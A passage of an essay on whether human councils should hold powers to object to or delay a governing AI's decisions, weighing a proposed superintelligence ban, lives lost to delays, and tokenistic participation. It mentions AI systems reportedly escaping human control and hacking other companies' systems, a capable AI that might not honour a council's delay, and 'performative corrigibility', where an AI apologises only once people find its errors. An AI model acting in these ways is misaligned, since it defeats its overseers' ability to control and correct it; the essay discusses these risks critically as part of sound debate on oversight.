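Sanders says he wants to stop people from creating systems "that humanity cannot fully control". The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. If companies cannot contain their current systems, it is hard to see why a much more capable one would wait 30 days at a council's request.

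The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement on superintelligence that has more than 133,000 signatories, according to Rost. They also ask for a prohibition, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Requiring public support addresses whether the AI should exist at all, which challenge powers do not. If a company built a governing AI without asking anyone and then let people delay its decisions, those people would still have had no say in whether it should exist.

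One reply is that a ban might fail, or hold only in some countries. Rost argues that responsible preparation includes both trying to prevent unsafe superintelligence and planning for the possibility of failure. Another reply is that human control does not by itself make people free. A single company or president in command of a very powerful AI could impose their will on everyone else. Pettit's test requires people to share control equally, so rights to object, delay and escalate would also be useful against the humans in charge of an obedient AI.

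Supporters of a ban can answer that planning for failure makes failure more likely. Governments might approve a dangerous system because a council would have the right to delay the system's decisions, much as Cederborg feared that programmers would rely too heavily on a Last Judge. This is a good reason not to treat challenge powers as permission to build such an AI. People don't need an AI's cooperation to refuse to build it, but once it is running, they may need its cooperation to delay anything. The case for the smaller powers is therefore much stronger where a ban has already failed or humans have lost control.

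### The cost of human obstruction

Others would object that the powers are too strong, because people would use them to delay decisions that save lives. Rost considers good results the strongest argument for AI government and thinks nobody should dismiss it. If institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes, a much better decision-maker has a serious claim to rule.

Suppose the basin AI makes 1,000 safety plans, of which 10 are faulty, and delaying a sound plan for a month causes one death on average. As in earlier examples, the council objects to 60% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones. It suspends 6 faulty plans and 99 sound ones, and the delays cause 99 deaths. Even if someone corrects all six faults, the corrections have to save an average of 16.5 lives each to offset those deaths.

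Estlund's argument does not fully answer this objection. Even if it shows that the AI has no right to rule, it does not show that the council has a right to let people drown. A patient may refuse an operation that would save her own life, but not one that would save her neighbour's. If the reservoir villages suspended a flood defence, people downstream who never agreed to wait might die. Those whom a delay would harm should therefore have a say in whether to impose it.

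It would be better to limit the delay power to irreversible decisions. If only 20 of the 1,000 plans were irreversible, the council would suspend about two sound ones at the same rate of false alarms. It would miss any faults in the other 980, but the AI could correct many of those later. Some deaths would remain, and people would have to decide whether having a say in the most serious decisions was worth that many lives.

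The objection also depends on knowing how many lives the AI's plans save. The council can count the people who died in a flood, but it needs a forecast to estimate how many would have died under a different plan, and it may be unable to check that forecast.

### When weak powers mislead

People might be better off with no powers than with powers that hide who is in charge. Arnstein, who classed consultation as tokenism, argued that participation without a transfer of power lets officials claim to have considered every side while only some people benefit. She called the two lowest rungs of her ladder, manipulation and therapy, nonparticipation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the participants. An AI that answered every objection so soothingly that people stopped objecting would belong on those rungs. Under open submission, the villagers would at least know they had no say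 and might look for another way to resist.

Arnstein's criticism applies less to a delay power. The rung above tokenism on her ladder of citizen participation is partnership, where citizens can negotiate with those in power. If the council could give up a 30-day suspension in return for a pipeline to the hill village, it would be close to partnership.

Weak powers can also shift blame onto the people who hold them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that public accounts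 focused on the pilots' mistakes, although reliance on automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

The council could end up in the same position. Suppose it receives a 300-page plan, finds no error in 30 days and lets the suspension run out. If the hill village's wells then dry up, the government that installed the AI could say that the council had its chance to object, and the right to object would protect the government and the AI from blame better than it protected the village.

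In *Non-Sovereign AI for Open Human Domains*, Satooka describes a related danger, "performative corrigibility", in which an AI accepts criticism and apologises, but only after people have found the error themselves. A council might take the apology as proof that its powers work, even though its members would still have to find every error. Satooka is an independent researcher who wrote the paper with help from several AI systems. The paper gives no evidence of how common the problem is.

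The best reply is that even weak powers can preserve what people will need to correct the AI later, including skill. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* that if AI makes all our decisions, even good ones, "our civic muscle atrophies". Tang describes how Taiwan's government invited people by text message to help decide what to do about fraudulent advertisements. In response, 447 citizens met in 44 online groups, where AI systems transcribed and helped run the discussions. Tang reports that the resulting proposals won more than 85% support across party lines, and that changes to the law passed within months.

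This suggests that people can practise making decisions with an AI's help, but in that case a legislature was ready to act on what they decided. Council members whose objections never changed anything might stop preparing. Even so, flight 447 is a warning about what happens when pilots must suddenly take over a task they rarely practise. A council that had studied a few dams each year would be better prepared to take back some control than people who had never studied one.

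Objections also leave a record. If a villager warned about the wells before the demolition, a later court could not accept the claim that nobody had foreseen the damage. The record could also protect the council by showing which data the council had asked for and never received. Someone other than the AI would need to keep the record.

People with a recognised right have standing to ask for a stronger one, and even a right that looks trivial can prove useful, as the French opposition found after 1974. Pettit says that laws cannot protect people who are too timid to assert their rights. People who have never used a right may find it harder to assert.

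But skills, records and standing help only if someone can still act on them later, and they help most while people can still change or withdraw the AI's mandate. They would not bring back the dam. The basin's rules could avoid some of the deception by stating that the council may delay a demolition but not prevent it, and that responsibility lies with whoever could have prevented it.
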